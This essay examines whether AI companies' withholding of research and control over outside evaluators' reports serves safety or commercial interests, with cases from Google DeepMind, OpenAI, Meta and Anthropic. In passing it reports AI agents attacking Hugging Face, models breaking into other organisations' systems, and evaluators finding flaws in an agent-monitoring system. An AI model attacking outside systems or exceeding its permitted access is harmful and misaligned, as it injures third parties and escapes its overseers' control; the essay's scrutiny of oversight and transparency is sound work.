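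Long-lived errors in capability research can benefit anyone who wants slower progress. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected scaling laws that OpenAI had published two years earlier. If OpenAI had kept those laws private, it might have wasted computation for longer. A long-lived error in a method for catching deceptive models has no such benefit, since developers may rely on the method while it doesn't work.

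Companies also withhold information about finished models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two cases from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and until then nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and never published a system card, its usual report on a model's tests and risks. Biosecurity officials can't prepare for a dangerous ability they haven't heard of, so the researcher Peter Wildeford wants companies to disclose such abilities when they notice them instead of waiting for a release.

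A report that leaves out too much detail can be almost as unhelpful as no report. One independent reviewer praised OpenAI for sharing its biological risk tests on the model o1-preview, but couldn't tell from them whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk.

Governments may not know about many AI incidents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute the allegation.

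Fear of speeding up AI progress justifies very little of this secrecy about models. A safety report can describe what a model did in a test without explaining how to train one. News of a new ability can encourage rivals, as it did with GPT-3, but they usually learn of it anyway when the company starts selling the model.

### Google's publication rules

Google was accused of suppressing research before it had strong commercial reasons to hide its methods. In 2020 it asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to withdraw a paper on the ethics of large language models, and she left soon afterwards. Fortune (2020) reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff the paper didn't meet the company's standards. Outsiders had trouble judging that explanation because Google was deciding whether to release criticism of a technology it used in its search engine.

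In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Google stopped letting researchers publish AI papers until it had had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report described in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. One reason was concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Google also sped up its process for turning papers into products.

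A rule that findings can be published only after they are used in a product delays other developers, but it makes little sense as a precaution against faster AI progress. Someone who thought a finding was dangerous because it would speed up progress wouldn't want it used in a product first, and wouldn't think that using it there made it safer to publish.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules again. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers that DeepMind considers "strategic" now wait six months before publication, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. TipRanks' *Google's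 DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition* reports that authors need several approvals, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely.

The most worrying claim is about papers that wouldn't have helped anyone build a better model. Researchers said DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company may have a reason to hold back work on a rival's flaws, because publishing it invites the rival to do the same.

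A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company still published hundreds of papers a year and didn't block papers about security vulnerabilities. Both statements could be true even if the researchers were right, because a comparison that makes Google's model look weak isn't about a security vulnerability. Nearly everyone on both sides spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check either account without seeing the withheld papers.

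The Next Web also quoted Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a company that makes AI for scientists. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules. AlphaFold may be a poor comparison, since a protein model gives rivals little help in building a chatbot, but requiring several approvals for every release will probably delay some harmless work too.

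In August 2026 Google moved control of its AI work from DeepMind's London headquarters to Silicon Valley. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Insider.gr's *Google*, the aim was to turn a research culture into a product-focused business. The move doesn't suggest Google will relax its publication rules.

DeepMind staff in Britain have protested against contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has since dropped the lifelong part for new employees but hasn't changed existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a danger to health and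 safety, but a complaint about an unpublished paper may not qualify. Most of what the public knows about DeepMind's publication rules came from current and former staff, so the clause makes it harder to find out how the company handles research.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computation used, and how the company built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. Fox Business quotes him as saying that if AGI is going to be "unbelievably potent", then "it just does not make sense to open-source".

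Sutskever was unusually frank about which of the two reasons mattered more. Without his remark, readers couldn't have told whether OpenAI would have published the details if it had no competitors. A rival could have used the omitted training method to build a similar model, whereas a researcher studying bias or copyright would have wanted the omitted description of the data. OpenAI could have published more about the data without revealing the method, though that might have exposed it to lawsuits.

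Meta had long let its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) work much like a university department. In autumn 2025 it began requiring an additional review before FAIR could publish its work, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some employees said this limited their scientific freedom, and Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, considered stepping down, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Sherwood News noted that Meta was also putting pressure on the lab over the direction of its research.

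LeCun told staff in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He had also rejected the large language models that Meta was investing in, so his departure is weak evidence of how much the review mattered to him. Still, a lab that attracts researchers by letting them publish risks losing them if it stops allowing it.

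### How a safety review can serve commercial ends

A company that sets up a committee to screen papers for safety can use most of the same process to screen them for commercial value. Staff already have to submit their drafts, the committee can delay them, and nobody outside the company sees the decisions. Wasil and colleagues suggested asking whether a result would help the company if another group had released it, which is much the same question a manager would ask to protect a product. Either reviewer would stop the training change in the sample paper, and the manager might be better at spotting it.

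The two reviewers would disagree about a result that embarrasses the company but doesn't help anyone train a model. Suppose the safety group works at a large company and finds that its chatbot still stores personal details the company claims to have removed. A reviewer worried about acceleration would have no reason to object to publishing this, but a manager would have several, and could say that the paper might help people extract the data. Outsiders would find that excuse hard to reject because it might be true.

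### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Outside evaluators could partly make up for unpublished research, because they can examine a company's work and report on it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

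Anthropic disputed part of this account and said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information, but that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

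Companies are reasonably concerned that an evaluator's report could help a competitor, because explaining why a model misbehaved may require describing how the company trained it. That description could also be an infohazard in the sense used here, so even an evaluator with no interest in the company's profits might agree to leave it out. But the company decides what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

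METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, had already faced this problem when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They admitted that their judgment calls were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A rule about redactions would not reveal that kind of influence, because the evaluators soften the text themselves.

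In another review that summer, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its system for monitoring AI agents but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A summary is a particularly weak substitute for a full report in this field because readers need to know a test's setting as well as its conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether a test result means much outside that setting.

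OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors are better on this point. Apollo Research can publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that also let Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Another assessor, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

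The agreements give assessors much less access than Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo has to inform OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is based on Apollo's own announcement.

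Money can influence an evaluator even when its contract doesn't restrict publishing. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is part of Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

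### Telling safety secrecy from commercial secrecy

An outsider can't read a withheld paper, but can look at how a company makes its decisions. Four tests seem useful:

- Has the company published its criteria for withholding papers?
- Does it publish how many it withholds, and for what reasons?
- Does anyone from outside take part in the decision?
- Does it release findings that make it look bad?

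Publishing a count of withheld papers would reveal very little to competitors. If a company said that it had withheld 12 of 300 papers in a year, eight because they made training cheaper and four to protect products, nobody could work out the methods. Outsiders could still see whether the share was growing and why. The count would miss papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal, so it works best alongside written criteria.

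The table shows what is publicly known about each organisation. A company may do more in private.

| | Published criteria for papers | Published count | Outsiders take part | Releases unfavourable findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | None known | None known | None known | Some, but staff say it held others back |
| OpenAI | None known | None known | Not for papers | Some, with redactions |
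| Anthropic | None known | None known | Not for papers | Some |
| Meta | None known | None known | None known | Unclear |
| Apollo Research | Yes | None known | None known | Unclear |
| Conjecture, before it wound down | Yes, in outline | None known | Yes, before release | Unclear |

None of the four large companies clearly passes any test except the last, and that only in part. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish an unflattering report, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures are valuable, but they concern incidents with outside victims, which a company can't easily keep quiet. Releasing a paper that nobody outside the company knows about would be stronger evidence. The two safety organisations did better on written criteria, although they had less to lose by publishing them.

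The condition for ending a delay also helps show its purpose. Under Google's 2023 rule, the delay ended after the company had its chance to use the finding. A delay meant to protect the public would end when the danger had passed or another team had published the same result.

### Does commercial secrecy slow AI development anyway?

One reply is that a company's motive for secrecy doesn't matter. If a cheaper training method would bring dangerous AI closer, hiding it does as much good whether the company acts out of greed or caution. Commercial secrecy may even be more reliable, since a company has a reason to guard a secret it profits from.

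The strongest example for this view is the transformer, which Google researchers invented and published in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, while Google was slow to turn it into products. If Google had kept the transformer private and been just as slow to use it, language models would probably have arrived later. Xataka On reports that one current DeepMind researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

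But a company that wants to profit from a secret normally uses it, so the effect on AI progress depends on who has it. Suppose a leading company is four months from a milestone and a follower is six months away. A new method shortens the wait by one month for any company that uses it, and nobody else discovers it in the meantime. The table gives the months until each company reaches the milestone.

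| | Published | Kept secret and used | Kept secret and not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader finds it** | Leader 3, follower 5 | Leader 3, follower 6 | Leader 4, follower 6 |
| **Follower finds it** | Leader 3, follower 5 | Leader 4, follower 5 | Leader 4, follower 6 |

If the leader finds the method, keeping it secret doesn't delay the milestone. The leader's advantage grows from two months to three, which would help if it spent the extra month on safety. If the follower finds the method, secrecy delays the milestone by a month compared with publication, but the gap between the companies shrinks to one month, and neither has much time for precautions.

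These figures leave out some slower effects. A leader that publishes nothing loses the improvements that others would have made to its method, as they did with the work on induction heads, which could slow the leader down over several years. But the follower may spend more if it believes that the leader has a secret advantage. The reply therefore holds fairly well for the spread of AI to more companies and much less well for the speed of the most advanced companies, which also have the most to withhold.

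Another drawback of commercial secrecy as a safety measure is that it ends when it stops being profitable. A company might publish a dangerous method to attract researchers or to weaken a rival that sells something similar.

### The sample paper at a large company

Suppose the safety group works at a company with rules like those the DeepMind researchers described. A reviewer recognises the 20% saving as strategic and puts the paper under a six-month embargo. The company's engineers hear about the training change and use it in their next large model. Other developers were assumed to need about six months to find the saving themselves, so they may learn nothing new from the paper when it appears.

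The embargo would therefore keep the saving from competitors for about as long as it was worth hiding, while the company used it the whole time. Safety researchers elsewhere would wait the same six months for the account of how the model stores information, unless the group could publish that part separately. If the company had withheld the change to avoid speeding up AI, it would have published the account immediately and kept the change out of its own training runs.
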